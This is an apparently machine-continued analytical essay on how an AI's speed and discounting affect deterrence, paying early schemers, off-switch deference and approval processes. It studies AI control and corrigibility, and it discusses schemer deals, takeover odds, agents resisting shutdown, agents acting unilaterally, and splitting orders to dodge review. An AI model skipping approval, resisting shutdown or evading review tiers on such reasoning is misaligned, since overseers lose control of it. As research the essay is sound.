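Paying the AI first is a form of lending that could produce very large gains. A human who lends $100 for 30 days and discounts at 5% a year needs $100.41 back to break even. The AI with r_A = 50 would gain from the loan even if it had to repay $6,000. Any continuously compounded interest rate between 5% and 5,000% a year leaves both better off if the AI repays, and slower people could live on the interest from such loans.

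Direct lending may still be impractical. If the human takes a week to check the AI's finances, 19 years pass for the AI, and the information may be useless by the end. Money might therefore have to pass through intermediaries that run at speeds in between. In a chain of three loans, each borrower could run ten times faster than its lender, so a day's check would take ten days of the borrower's time instead of 1,000.

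Each intermediary would charge for its work and for the risk of default, but the gap between 5% and 5,000% is easily wide enough to cover those charges. A single intermediary would be enough if it thought as fast as the borrower but was as patient as the human. At k = 18, the human might need only a program that monitors the borrower's accounts.

### When a late penalty still deters

The prospect of future business may hold the parties to an agreement that no court will enforce. In another prisoner's dilemma, the AI earns 5 a day by cheating a human who cooperates, 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. Once the human discovers that the AI has cheated, the human never cooperates again, a strategy economists call a grim trigger.

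The AI keeps earning 5 until the human finds out and reacts. Let δ be its discount factor over this detection lag. A fraction 1 − δ of the value of a constant income falls within the lag, and the remaining δ comes after it. Cheating is therefore worth an average of 5(1 − δ) + 1δ a day, and cooperating is worth 4. The AI is deterred if

4 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/4

Since δ is e^(−r_A·lag), the longest lag that still deters the AI is ln 4 divided by r_A.

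| How the AI discounts | r_A per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
| Own clock, k = 1,000 | 50 | 10 days |
| Own clock, k = 18 | 0.9 | 18 months |
| Wall clock, with replacement expected once a year | 1.05 | 16 months |
| Wall clock | 0.05 | 28 years |

For an AI that discounts at 5% per subjective year, the permissible lag is 28 subjective years at any speed, but at k = 1,000 those years pass in ten days. The human, who discounts at 5% by the wall clock, is much easier to deter than the fastest AI in the table. The third row applies to an AI that doesn't care what happens after its replacement. The prospect of replacement shortens its permissible lag about as much as running 18 times faster on its own clock would.

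The threshold of 1/4 depends on the payoffs. In general, it is the extra income the AI gets from cheating instead of cooperating, divided by the difference between its income while cheating and its income during retaliation. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's game, the AI earns 9 by cheating, 5 by cooperating and 4 during retaliation, so the threshold is 4/5. The human would have to detect cheating within 1.6 days if r_A is 50, or within four and a half years if it is 0.05.

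Retaliation doesn't have to be permanent. In the 5-4-1 game, the AI gains 1 a day during the lag and loses 3 a day during retaliation, so retaliation against a patient AI needs to last only about a third as long as the lag. An impatient AI gives the later loss less weight.

| Detection lag | Shortest retaliation, own clock, k = 1,000 | Shortest retaliation, wall clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9 hours | 8 hours |
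| 7 days | 5.6 days | 2.3 days |
| 9 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| 10 days | 28 days | 3.3 days |
| 11 days | None is long enough | 3.7 days |

Near the limit, detecting cheating sooner helps far more than punishing it for longer. Delay also weakens fines. If the AI with r_A = 50 gains $100 by cheating and pays a fine 30 days later, the fine must be at least $6,092 to deter it. After 90 days, the fine must be about $22.6 million. For an AI that discounts at 5% by the wall clock, $101.24 is enough after 90 days. These figures assume that the human always detects cheating. If the human detects it only half the time, the fine must be twice as large.

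Impatience also protects the AI from extortion. In an example from *Evolution of Impatience*, one player chooses whether to give a gift that leaves them worse off, while an opponent chooses whether to drown them in burning oil. A credible threat of future burning can force a patient player to give the gift, but it has no effect on a player who doesn't care about the future. Similarly, a human could threaten a patient AI with a penalty next year to make it keep a fair agreement or accept an unfair one. The threat would fail for either purpose against an AI that discounts at 50 a year.

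### Proposals to pay AI systems

Some AI safety researchers want to make deals with AI systems that may have goals of their own. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. A developer might offer such an AI a donation to a foundation that represents its interests. In return, the AI would reveal its real goals, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws.

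Stastny and colleagues expected most of the donation to stay invested in escrow, held by a third party until the conditions for payment are met. The developer would release it only after the world had passed safely through the transition to advanced AI. By then, better tools might make it possible to tell from stored records whether the AI had held back useful ideas or sabotaged its work. They acknowledged that this arrangement fails if the AI strongly prefers to use its resources now.

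How badly the escrow fails depends on which clock the AI uses. Suppose the escrow holds $1 million for five years and earns 5% a year, continuously compounded. An AI that discounts at 5% a year by the wall clock values it at the full $1 million today, because the interest exactly offsets the discounting. An AI that discounts at the same rate by its own clock values it at about $14,000 if k = 18. At k = 1,000, no realistic sum would be large enough to matter to the AI. The developer could instead offer the AI with k = 18 $50,000 today, which would be better for the AI and much cheaper for the developer.

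An AI may also doubt that it will be paid. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a follow-up to this proposal, points out that AIs can't legally own property or enforce contracts. Even if an AI had the login details for a bank account, someone could empty the account before the AI spent the money. Developers also control much of what an AI sees, so it may suspect that the offer is a test. A company that makes a sincere promise today may also lack the power to keep it in ten years.

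Such doubts reduce the value of late payment however fast the AI thinks. If the AI expects a 10% risk per year that the promise will lapse, the escrow is worth $607,000 to the patient AI instead of $1 million. The developer can make up for this by putting $1.65 million in escrow, but a very large offer may seem less believable.

Finnveden (2025), in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, gave a rough example of how distrust makes an offer worth less. Suppose humans sincerely offer AIs half of all future resources, but have only a 50% chance of keeping the promise. If the AIs halve the value again because they can't fully trust the evidence, the offer is worth 12.5% of those resources to them. It might therefore dissuade them from a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but not one with a 20% chance.

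However impatient the AIs are, discounting changes this comparison only if one of the two rewards comes sooner. If a takeover would bring the AIs their resources five years before the humans paid, a discount rate of 5% per wall-clock year would reduce the offer's relative value from 12.5% to 9.7%, and the AIs would then prefer to attempt the takeover.

Finnveden distinguished long-term promises from short-term offers, such as computing time or a guarantee that the developer won't run copies of the AI on certain inputs. Short-term offers require fewer resources and are easier for the AI to verify. But AIs that care mainly about the near future also pose less risk of a takeover, so a deal with them may achieve less. Finnveden thought short-term offers could still work on AIs that care about both the near and distant future. Such offers could also persuade an otherwise harmless AI to reveal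 that its training had failed.

The best time to pay also depends on what the developer is buying. The *Taxonomy* favours payments that the AI can verify and nobody can take back, especially for evidence of misalignment, which developers can often check at once. Stastny and colleagues supported paying immediately when an AI can demonstrate better behaviour right away, partly because this builds a record of kept promises. But it may take months or years to find out whether an AI did its best on safety research, so paying in full in advance would remove much of its incentive to try.

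The developer can pay part of the sum at once and hold back just enough to deter cheating. Suppose the AI could gain $10,000 by sabotaging its work, and the developer needs 30 days to check the work. The withheld payment must then be worth at least $10,000 to the AI today.

| How the AI discounts | Amount to hold back for 30 days |
|---|---|
| Wall clock, 5% | $10,041 |
| Own clock, k = 18 | $10,768 |
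| Own clock, k = 1,000 | $609,000 |

The developer can safely pay the rest immediately if the AI can't use the money to cause harm. Checking for longer gives the developer better information but requires a larger payment. *Only Time Will Tell* analyses this trade-off for an impatient agent whose work has lasting effects. If the agent is neutral about risk, the best contract pays only for the strongest evidence of good performance, and on at most two dates.

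Another proposal, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, is to make regular payments to an AI, which loses all future payments if it rebels and fails. To the AI, those payments are worth the yearly amount divided by r_A. A promise of $1 million a year indefinitely is worth $20 million to an AI that discounts at 5% a year by the wall clock. If the AI discounts at 5% a year by its own clock, the promise is worth $1.1 million at k = 18 and $20,000 at k = 1,000. Even a patient AI could be too expensive to pay. Forethought estimates that a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would require more than half of the universe's resources.

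Finnveden opposed attempts to deter, punish or threaten AIs and preferred deals that benefit both sides. Holding back a bonus until the AI has earned it seems compatible with that advice, but imposing a fine does not.

According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, have already tried a small deal with Claude 3 Opus. They let it object to tasks it didn't want to do, and some offers included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objection to Fish.

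The result doesn't show how much Claude would discount a late payment, since the offers tested the effect of money rather than its timing. The dated payments in *EconEvals* don't show this either, because the models were choosing for a user. A developer could test the assumption behind escrow by offering an AI a smaller donation today or a larger one in a year, and paying whichever it chose.

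## Working out whether the AI will wait for approval

An AI purchasing agent that needs its manager's approval for a contract can sign now without it, drop the contract, or ask and wait until Tuesday for the answer. The agent defers if it asks and then accepts the answer. A payment or the threat of a penalty might make it defer, but it may also want the answer because the manager knows something it doesn't.

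### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game between a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the human decide whether to allow it. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but only the human knows U.

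Suppose the contract has a 0.8 probability of saving the firm $10,000 and a 0.2 probability of clashing with plans that only the manager knows about, which would lose the firm $20,000. In thousands of dollars, signing without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the agent asks, the manager approves a good contract and refuses a bad one, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. In general, if U is the contract's value to the firm and E denotes an average, asking is worth E[max(U,0)], while the better of signing without asking and not signing is worth max(E[U],0).

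Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking is never the worse choice if the human decides rationally, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Such a robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because the human presses it only when stopping is better. This holds only if the human's answer carries information. If the manager approved contracts by tossing a coin, asking would be worth only 2.

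Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The result suggests that an AI could be corrigible without explicit rules about obedience, if it is unsure what people want and expects them to know. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

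### Adding the wait

The off-switch game has no delay, and asking costs nothing. A slow human requires an extension that is not in the original paper. Multiply the value of asking by the AI's discount factor over the approval latency L, and subtract the cost of asking, c. The AI then asks and waits if

e^(−r_A·L) · E[max(U,0)] − c > max(E[U],0)

In the example with c = 0, the left side is 8 times the discount factor and the right side is 4, so the agent waits only while its discount factor is above one half. The longest it will wait is therefore ln 2 / r_A. With a discount rate of 5% per year of the agent's own time, this limit is about five days at k = 1,000 and 73 minutes at k = 100,000.

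The limit also depends on how likely the agent thinks a loss is. The table keeps the gain at $10,000 and the loss at $20,000.

| Chance of a loss | Wall clock, any k | Own clock, k = 18 | Own clock, k = 1,000 | Own clock, k = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 years | 9 months | 5 days | 73 minutes |
| 5% | 2.2 years | 45 days | 19.5 hours | 12 minutes |
| 1% | 5 months | 8 days | 3.6 hours | 2 minutes |
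| 0.1% | 15 days | 19.5 hours | 21 minutes | 13 seconds |

An agent that is nearly sure of the answer gains little by hearing it, so a small loss from delay is enough to stop it from asking. At k = 18, an agent that measures time by its own clock would wait a day for approval if it saw a 1% chance of a loss, but not if it saw a 0.1% chance.

Fast thinking can weaken deference even without impatience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the robot can learn about U only from the human. They warned that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. A fast agent could read the firm's files within an hour of sending its request. If the files lowered its estimate of the risk from 20% to 1%, the longest wait it would accept at k = 1,000 would fall from five days to under four hours.

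The agent will wait longer when the possible loss is larger. A 1% chance of losing $500,000 justifies a wait of about five days at k = 1,000, the same as a 20% chance of losing $20,000. If the possible loss is so large that signing without approval would lose money on average, the agent's alternative to asking is to drop the contract and get nothing, so it will wait for any length of time as long as asking is free. Impatience therefore leads an AI to skip approval only for plans it already favours.

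Asking usually has some cost, c, such as the manager's time. If c is $1,000, the five-day limit falls to about three and a half days. If c is $4,000, the agent doesn't ask even when the reply is instant.

The agent may not know how long the reply will take. If replies arrive at random at an average rate of a per year, the average discount factor is a/(a + r_A). The factor is above one half when the average wait is shorter than 1/r_A, which is 7.3 days at k = 1,000. The agent accepts a longer average wait than when the delay is fixed, because some replies come early.

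### Whether the AI has its own reason to hurry

The manager would also prefer an earlier contract to a later one, but at a discount rate of 5% a year, the manager would rather check the contract than let the agent sign it unseen, unless checking took more than 14 years. An agent that values outcomes and their timing as the manager does would also accept a wait of up to 14 years, however fast it runs, so its speed alone gives it no reason to skip approval.

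Such an agent might still act without asking in an emergency. If the supplier withdraws an average of two quotes a year, the longest the agent will wait for approval falls from 14 years to four months. The manager's limit falls equally, so the manager would also want the agent to sign if the answer were going to take longer than four months.

Speed can make the agent skip approval only if the agent has its own time preferences or a task objective that penalises delay. Its own time preferences can do more damage than the waiting condition suggests, because that condition assumes that gains and losses arrive together. Suppose instead that the contract always brings in $10,000 at once, and with probability 0.2 a hidden clause costs the firm $30,000 a month later. The manager still sees a net loss of about $20,000 in the bad case. An agent with k = 1,000 that discounts on its own clock values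 the later cost at only $490 today, so it sees the contract as profitable in both cases. It values signing at $9,900 and asking at $8,000, so it would sign without approval even if the manager could answer immediately.

A task objective can have a similar effect on an agent with no impatience. If the agent's score falls by $500 for every hour the job takes, it will wait at most eight hours in the original example. If training has taught it to discount by 0.1% per step, its discount factor reaches one half after 693 steps, which takes about five hours at Astra's rate of about 140 steps an hour. The agent would therefore sign rather than wait overnight, unless it paused while waiting.

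Delay seems to do little harm in many real tasks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of deployed AI agents, found that 66% of the agents surveyed could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no explicit limit. In the study's interviews, only 5 of 20 cases required real-time responses, including agents that talk to customers by voice. These figures show how long people will wait for an agent, but a task that can wait ten minutes for software may still suffer if it waits a day for a person's approval.

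### Humans who make mistakes

The manager may also give the wrong answer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the AI has about U. It treats a human who sometimes chooses wrongly as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite goal. To work out how much asking is worth, the AI then needs only the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case.

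If the manager is right 90% of the time about both good and bad contracts, asking is worth

0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.8

instead of 8. This reduces the longest wait at k = 1,000 from five days to just under four. At 75% accuracy, asking is worth 5 and the limit is about a day and a half. Below two thirds, the agent does better to sign, however quickly the manager replies.

Wängberg and colleagues noted that people sometimes choose badly because they can't process information fast enough, as in stock trades that take milliseconds. A faster AI may therefore trust human answers less and be less willing to wait for them. This can be reasonable. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

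People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The off-switch game models this by having the human approve an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how random the human's choices are. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives an exact condition for an AI whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The AI defers if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). The contract has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12, in thousands of dollars. For a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the agent would ask as long as β is no more than 18. At that value, the manager approves a $10,000 gain only 64% of the time and refuses a $20,000 loss 75% of the time. The condition for asking is therefore fairly easy to meet when the reply is free and immediate.

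### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The manager knows the firm's plans, but the agent may have read clauses in the contract that the manager has not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied this situation. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

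| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks and can't describe the code, she should approve only when her system is new, which yields 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and requests approval only for the new code, they get 1.75. This works better because the old code can do little harm, and because she can tell from a request that the code is new and answer accordingly. The best plan for a fully cooperative AI and a perfectly rational human therefore has the AI take some actions without approval.

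Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always defer without loss if the human has all the relevant information the AI has. If the AI has all the human's relevant information, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, the effect of information is hard to predict. Telling the human more can make the AI defer less, and so can telling the AI less. If the AI can report everything it has observed, it can again always defer without loss, but letting it send a slightly longer message that still can't convey everything may reduce deference.

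These results assume that feedback is free and immediate. If feedback is delayed, even full communication doesn't guarantee that the assistant will wait for it. Suppose the assistant can say which code it has. For the old code, asking is worth 1.5 on average and acting is worth 1, so the assistant asks only if its discount factor is above two thirds. If it discounts by its own clock and k = 1,000, it will wait at most about three days. For the new code, acting without approval is worth nothing on average, so the assistant waits however long she takes.

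### Learning when to ask

In the models above, the AI calculates the best choice from known probabilities. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the AI learns when to ask. At each step, it chooses whether to act by itself or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change the action only if the AI asks and the human has chosen to oversee. In the main version, both receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small fixed penalties for asking and overseeing.

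Overman and Bayati proved that if the AI gains by acting alone instead of asking, the human doesn't lose by it. The proof assumes that a single number tracks what either side gains by changing its own behaviour, and that the human doesn't benefit from being asked more often for reasons outside that number. Both assumptions hold automatically when the human and the AI have identical rewards.

Tests of the approach used 144 tasks in which the user's instructions left out something important, such as how much cryptocurrency to buy. Two versions of a language model with 30 billion parameters were trained, one to play the AI and the other to play the human. On tasks kept out of training, the model playing the AI asked 99.4% of the time in risky situations and 3.9% in safe ones. The model playing the human chose to oversee at similar rates. Real people may be less consistent and slower to answer.

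The game gives both players the same discount factor, so it doesn't cover an AI that discounts future rewards at its own rate. A separate result allows the players' rewards to differ by private amounts of up to κ per step. If the AI then gains by acting alone, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor per step. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this upper limit is 40, close to the penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in one of Overman and Bayati's experiments. The actual loss may be smaller. In a test with unequal costs, they still trained the players to avoid every unsafe action.

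Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, combined the fixed costs with private information on both sides. In the main example, a warehouse robot notices that a shelf is about to collapse, which the human operator can't see. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that taking an item from the shelf is hazardous. A hazardous retrieval is worth −840 to her and a safe one is worth 430, so a retrieval is worth 49 to her on average. If she learns nothing from being asked, she will let the robot proceed. The robot expects this, so it avoids the asking cost of 100 by not asking, and knocks over the stack.

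The accident doesn't happen if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it sees a hazard. The robot doesn't know whether this operator minds the damage, and asking is then worthwhile if there is more than a 12% chance (100/840) that she does.

Tong also considered an operator who takes the request into account only in the next round. Asking in every round is then better for the robot than never asking if that chance is above 12% divided by γ. With γ = 0.87, the discount factor for one day at k = 1,000, the threshold is 14%. The increase is small, but the robot in this model doesn't wait, and it carries out the first hazardous retrieval before the operator takes the request into account.

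### Models in which the answer takes time

Some work on delegation explicitly accounts for waiting. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software agents that arranged meetings for a research group. An agent could decide whether its user would attend, or leave the decision to the user. In this model, the value of asking is the expected quality of the user's decision minus the loss from waiting, averaged over how long the user might take to reply. The loss is measured for the whole group, for example while colleagues sit in a meeting room, so it doesn't depend on how fast the agent thinks.

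In an early version, agents waited indefinitely for their users, and colleagues wasted time at meetings. Scerri and colleagues then had agents decide for themselves after five minutes without a reply. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. Later agents could plan several moves ahead, such as postponing a meeting to give the user longer to answer. They made thousands of decisions over several months, and the researchers judged these consistently sensible.

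Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied several agents that share one busy human. Each agent lacks a fact that may or may not be in the firm's records. It can search for the fact, ask the human, or do other parts of its task. The human is available in each period with probability a, so the average wait is 1/a periods, and each period of delay costs w. If an agent has asked and has no other work, it should keep searching while the human is away if

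q · (η + w/a) > c

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the human's time to answer, and c in this formula is the cost of a search.

If the cost of delay depends on wall-clock time, the agent's speed doesn't change the waiting cost in this formula. When an agent searches ten times faster, each period is a tenth as long, so the human takes ten times as many periods to reply, but each period costs a tenth as much. If the cost of delay depends on time by the agent's own clock, w stays the same and the waiting cost rises tenfold.

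Wang and colleagues showed that an agent with other work may do better to ask its question sooner, because it can work while the human answers. In one of their examples, the chance that the human has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work is added. However, no agent in this model can finish by guessing the missing fact, so the model describes when a cooperative agent should ask but does not cover the temptation to proceed without an answer.

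An AI may need many answers from a human during a longer task. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, extended the off-switch game to repeated decisions. In one case, a robot proposes a harmful action and the human tells it to shut down with 99 rounds remaining. The robot does better to stay on and propose something else. If the human can also say "wait", the robot accepts shutdown, because the order then means that no other action is worth trying. When each question lowers the payoff, including through the time spent waiting, a robot that is sure enough does best to act without asking. Freedman and Gleave left out discounting to keep the calculations simple.

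An AI may also hurry because another AI could act first. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by doing what the other does, so both waiting and both acting can be equilibria. Suppose the 6 comes only after a delay and the 4 comes at once. Both systems can then keep waiting only if their discount factors over the delay are at least two thirds. If they discount by their own clocks at k = 1,000, the delay can last up to about three days. With a longer delay, acting is better even if the rival is sure to wait.

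| Model | Cost of asking | Treatment of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | None | None |
| Wängberg and colleagues | None | None |
| Garber and colleagues | None | None |
| Agrawal and colleagues | None | None, but a rival may act first |
| Freedman and Gleave | Fixed, including time spent waiting | No discounting |
| Overman and Bayati | Fixed | The answer comes within the same step |
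| Tong | Fixed | In one version, the human reacts a round late |
| Wang and colleagues | Fixed | Uncertain reply time, with a cost for each period |
| Scerri and colleagues | Depends on the wait | Uncertain reply time, with a cost that grows |

None of these models gives the AI a different discount rate from the human's. The limits of five days and 73 minutes therefore come from the extension alone, and no experiment has tested them.

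### Deference as a bargain or a disposition

In all these models, deference is a bargain in which the AI gives up time for information, and it defers only as long as it expects to gain. Training might instead give an AI a disposition to wait for approval that doesn't depend on expected gain, so the length of the wait wouldn't affect its decision.

The case for the bargain is that the AI asks questions when they are useful. Freedman and Gleave described a household robot that is perfectly corrigible but nearly useless, because it asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug or touches a cushion. A robot that asks only when it is unsure would be a better assistant, provided it judges its own uncertainty well. Their examples also suggest that a failed bargain need not be catastrophic. The robots that ignored a shutdown order usually paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely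 to carry out the plan the human had rejected.

The main objection is that the AI's calculation may be wrong. Suppose the contract has a 20% chance of causing a loss, but the agent mistakenly puts it at 0.1%. At k = 1,000 on its own clock, it isn't willing to wait more than 21 minutes, so it signs without approval. On average, this leaves the firm $4,000 worse off than asking would have, and the agent skips the check that would have caught its mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that designers should expect errors in the first version of an advanced system and want it to accept correction anyway. According to *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Carey wanted systems to obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, it might be enough for one small, verified part of the program to work, even if the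 AI's beliefs and its model of human values are faulty.

A disposition to defer could meet that standard, but an AI that always defers will obey a confused human as readily as a sensible one, and will let a valuable quote expire while it waits for a routine signature. Training may also fail to produce the disposition. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents refused to shut down so that they could finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

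Training might produce only a strong dislike of acting without approval. Suppose that signing without asking feels to the agent like a loss of $3,000. Signing is then worth only $1,000 to it, and the longest wait at k = 1,000 rises from five days to 15. If the dislike is worth $4,000 or more, the agent waits indefinitely. But if the contract is ten times larger and the dislike is still worth $4,000, the limit falls to about six days. A fixed dislike therefore only raises the amount the agent must stand to gain before it breaks the bargain. To keep the bargain however large the contract is, the agent has to rank approval above everything it could gain from the task.

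Making the AI more patient is only a partial alternative. Patience makes it more willing to wait for an answer, but EA Crux Project's *Corrigibility Failure* reports a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that patience trades off against willingness to be shut down. Suppose an AI could pay $1,000 today to disable its off switch and gain $10,000 in a month. A patient AI with bad goals would pay, but one that discounts at a continuous rate of 50 a year would value the later gain at only $164 and leave the switch alone.

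For an AI that discounts at 5% a year by the wall clock, the two kinds of deference rarely lead to different choices about a one-day wait. In the contract example, such an AI would skip the wait only if it put the chance of a loss below about 1 in 15,000. The two kinds of deference differ most when an AI is both impatient and confident. If the AI's impatience follows its own clock, a disposition to defer therefore matters more as k rises.

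An experiment could test whether an AI's deference depends on how long approval takes by giving it the same risky decision with approval times of a minute, a day and a month. The delays would have to be real, and the AI would need a real reason to finish early. If it asks for approval less often as the wait grows, its deference is at least partly a bargain. Overman and Bayati's model asked in 99.4% of risky situations, but every answer came within the same step, so that figure doesn't show whether the model would ask as often if it had to wait.

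## Designing an approval process for a faster AI

Suppose a purchasing agent sends its manager 400 requests a day and each takes two minutes to review, for a total of 13.3 hours of work. In an eight-hour day, the manager can review 240 requests, which leaves 160 unreviewed. After five days, 800 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than three working days. The approval latency, L, keeps growing even though the manager works at a constant pace.

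The manager can keep up only by approving some requests unread. If each of those approvals takes five seconds, the manager can clear all 400 requests in a day by reading 233 and approving the other 167 unread. If the firm then installs a faster agent that sends 800, the manager can read only about 216 of them, and the share read falls from 58% to 27%.

### How often people approve

The best data on this come from programming agents. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. A later article, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. When Claude instead presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

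Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An outside firm tested users' care for Anthropic in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic published the results to explain why an automatic reviewer, called auto mode, would replace user approval by default.

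Some users switch approval off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start that way. Another Anthropic study, covered by the news site The Decoder, found that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions and give it more freedom as they gain experience. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that users of Cursor, a rival programming tool, stop reading requests carefully when they see too many.

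An inattentive reviewer also weakens the agent's reason to ask. In the contract example, signing without approval is worth $4,000 on average, and asking a perfect manager is worth $8,000. Suppose the manager approves 97% of good contracts and catches 5% of bad ones, like the testers late in a session. In thousands of dollars, asking is then worth

0.8 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.95 × 20 = 3.96

This is slightly less than the value of signing without approval, so an agent that wants only what is best for the firm would stop asking, even if the answer came instantly. At the testers' average of 13.6%, asking is worth $4,304, and an agent with k = 1,000 that discounts on its own clock would wait at most 13 hours for an answer.

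### Eight measures

Whoever sets up the process can change how long approval takes, how many requests there are, how long each side needs to reply after a refusal, or how much the agent minds waiting.

| Measure | What it changes | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Quicker or tiered review | L | Purchases cluster just below the limit for human review |
| Permission in advance | Number of requests, and D_A in a negotiation | Spending that nobody reviews keeps growing |
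| Batching | Number of separate reviews, at the price of a longer L | Requests late in a batch get less time and more approvals |
| Default when no answer comes | Puts an upper limit on L | The default settles many cases, or requests bunch outside working hours |
| Pausing the agent | The part of r_A that follows the agent's own clock | Approved deals fall through because prices or stock have changed |
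| Reversible provisional steps | The loss that L causes | Cancellations come too late or cost more than expected |
| Fixed intervals between offers | D_A and D_H | The parties settle between the scheduled times |
| Treating waiting as free | r_A | Quotes expire, or the agent asks less often when answers are slow |

### Reviewing less, and more carefully

The most obvious way to shorten L is to hire more reviewers. Two people could handle 400 requests a day, but 800 requests would need four, and each would still spend the day mostly approving harmless purchases.

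Tiered review sends a person only the riskiest requests. In auto mode, Claude can read files without a check, and it can also edit files inside the project because the user can undo those edits. A language model reviews the remaining actions in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check of the flagged ones reduces this to 0.4%. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude has to stop and consult the user.

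The automatic reviewer makes mistakes too. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example because the user had approved something similar before. In the later study with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89% of them, far more than the human testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

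A fast agent has plenty of time to prepare a persuasive case for any action it proposes. Anthropic's reviewer therefore sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. It did worse in tests when it could read the explanations. A manager can take a similar precaution by reading the contract before the agent's argument for it.

Some checks need no judgement. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest. A short program that compares the price with the firm's limit would catch most of these contracts before they reached the manager.

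Tiers fail when the agent can choose which tier its request falls into. If purchases above $500 need the manager's signature, an agent can avoid the wait by splitting a $2,000 order into five $400 orders. To prevent this, the limit should apply to the total the agent spends with each supplier over a week.

Giving permission in advance eliminates whole classes of requests and helps the agent bargain. In the supplier's contract, the agent's share fell from 60% to 4% when the manager had to approve each counteroffer. If the manager approves a price range before the talks start, the agent can reply within the hour and its share returns to 60%.

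People tend to make such permissions too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. About 5% of users allowed any command at all, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules this broad.

An expiry date does little to limit a fast agent's permission to buy things, because the agent can make thousands of purchases in a week. A limit on the number of purchases or total spending works at any speed.

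Batching lets the manager review related requests together. Suppose the agent groups its 400 requests into 40 plans of ten, and the manager needs eight minutes for each plan. Reviewing them then takes 5.3 hours instead of 13.3. If the manager reviews plans every four hours, a request waits two hours longer on average, which matters little unless the agent is very impatient. The manager can also spot a split order more easily when its parts arrive together.

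The 39% rejection rate suggests that users examine plans more closely than single commands, although some may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. A user may still miss one bad purchase among nine good ones, and a button that approves the whole batch with one click makes this more likely.

### When nobody answers

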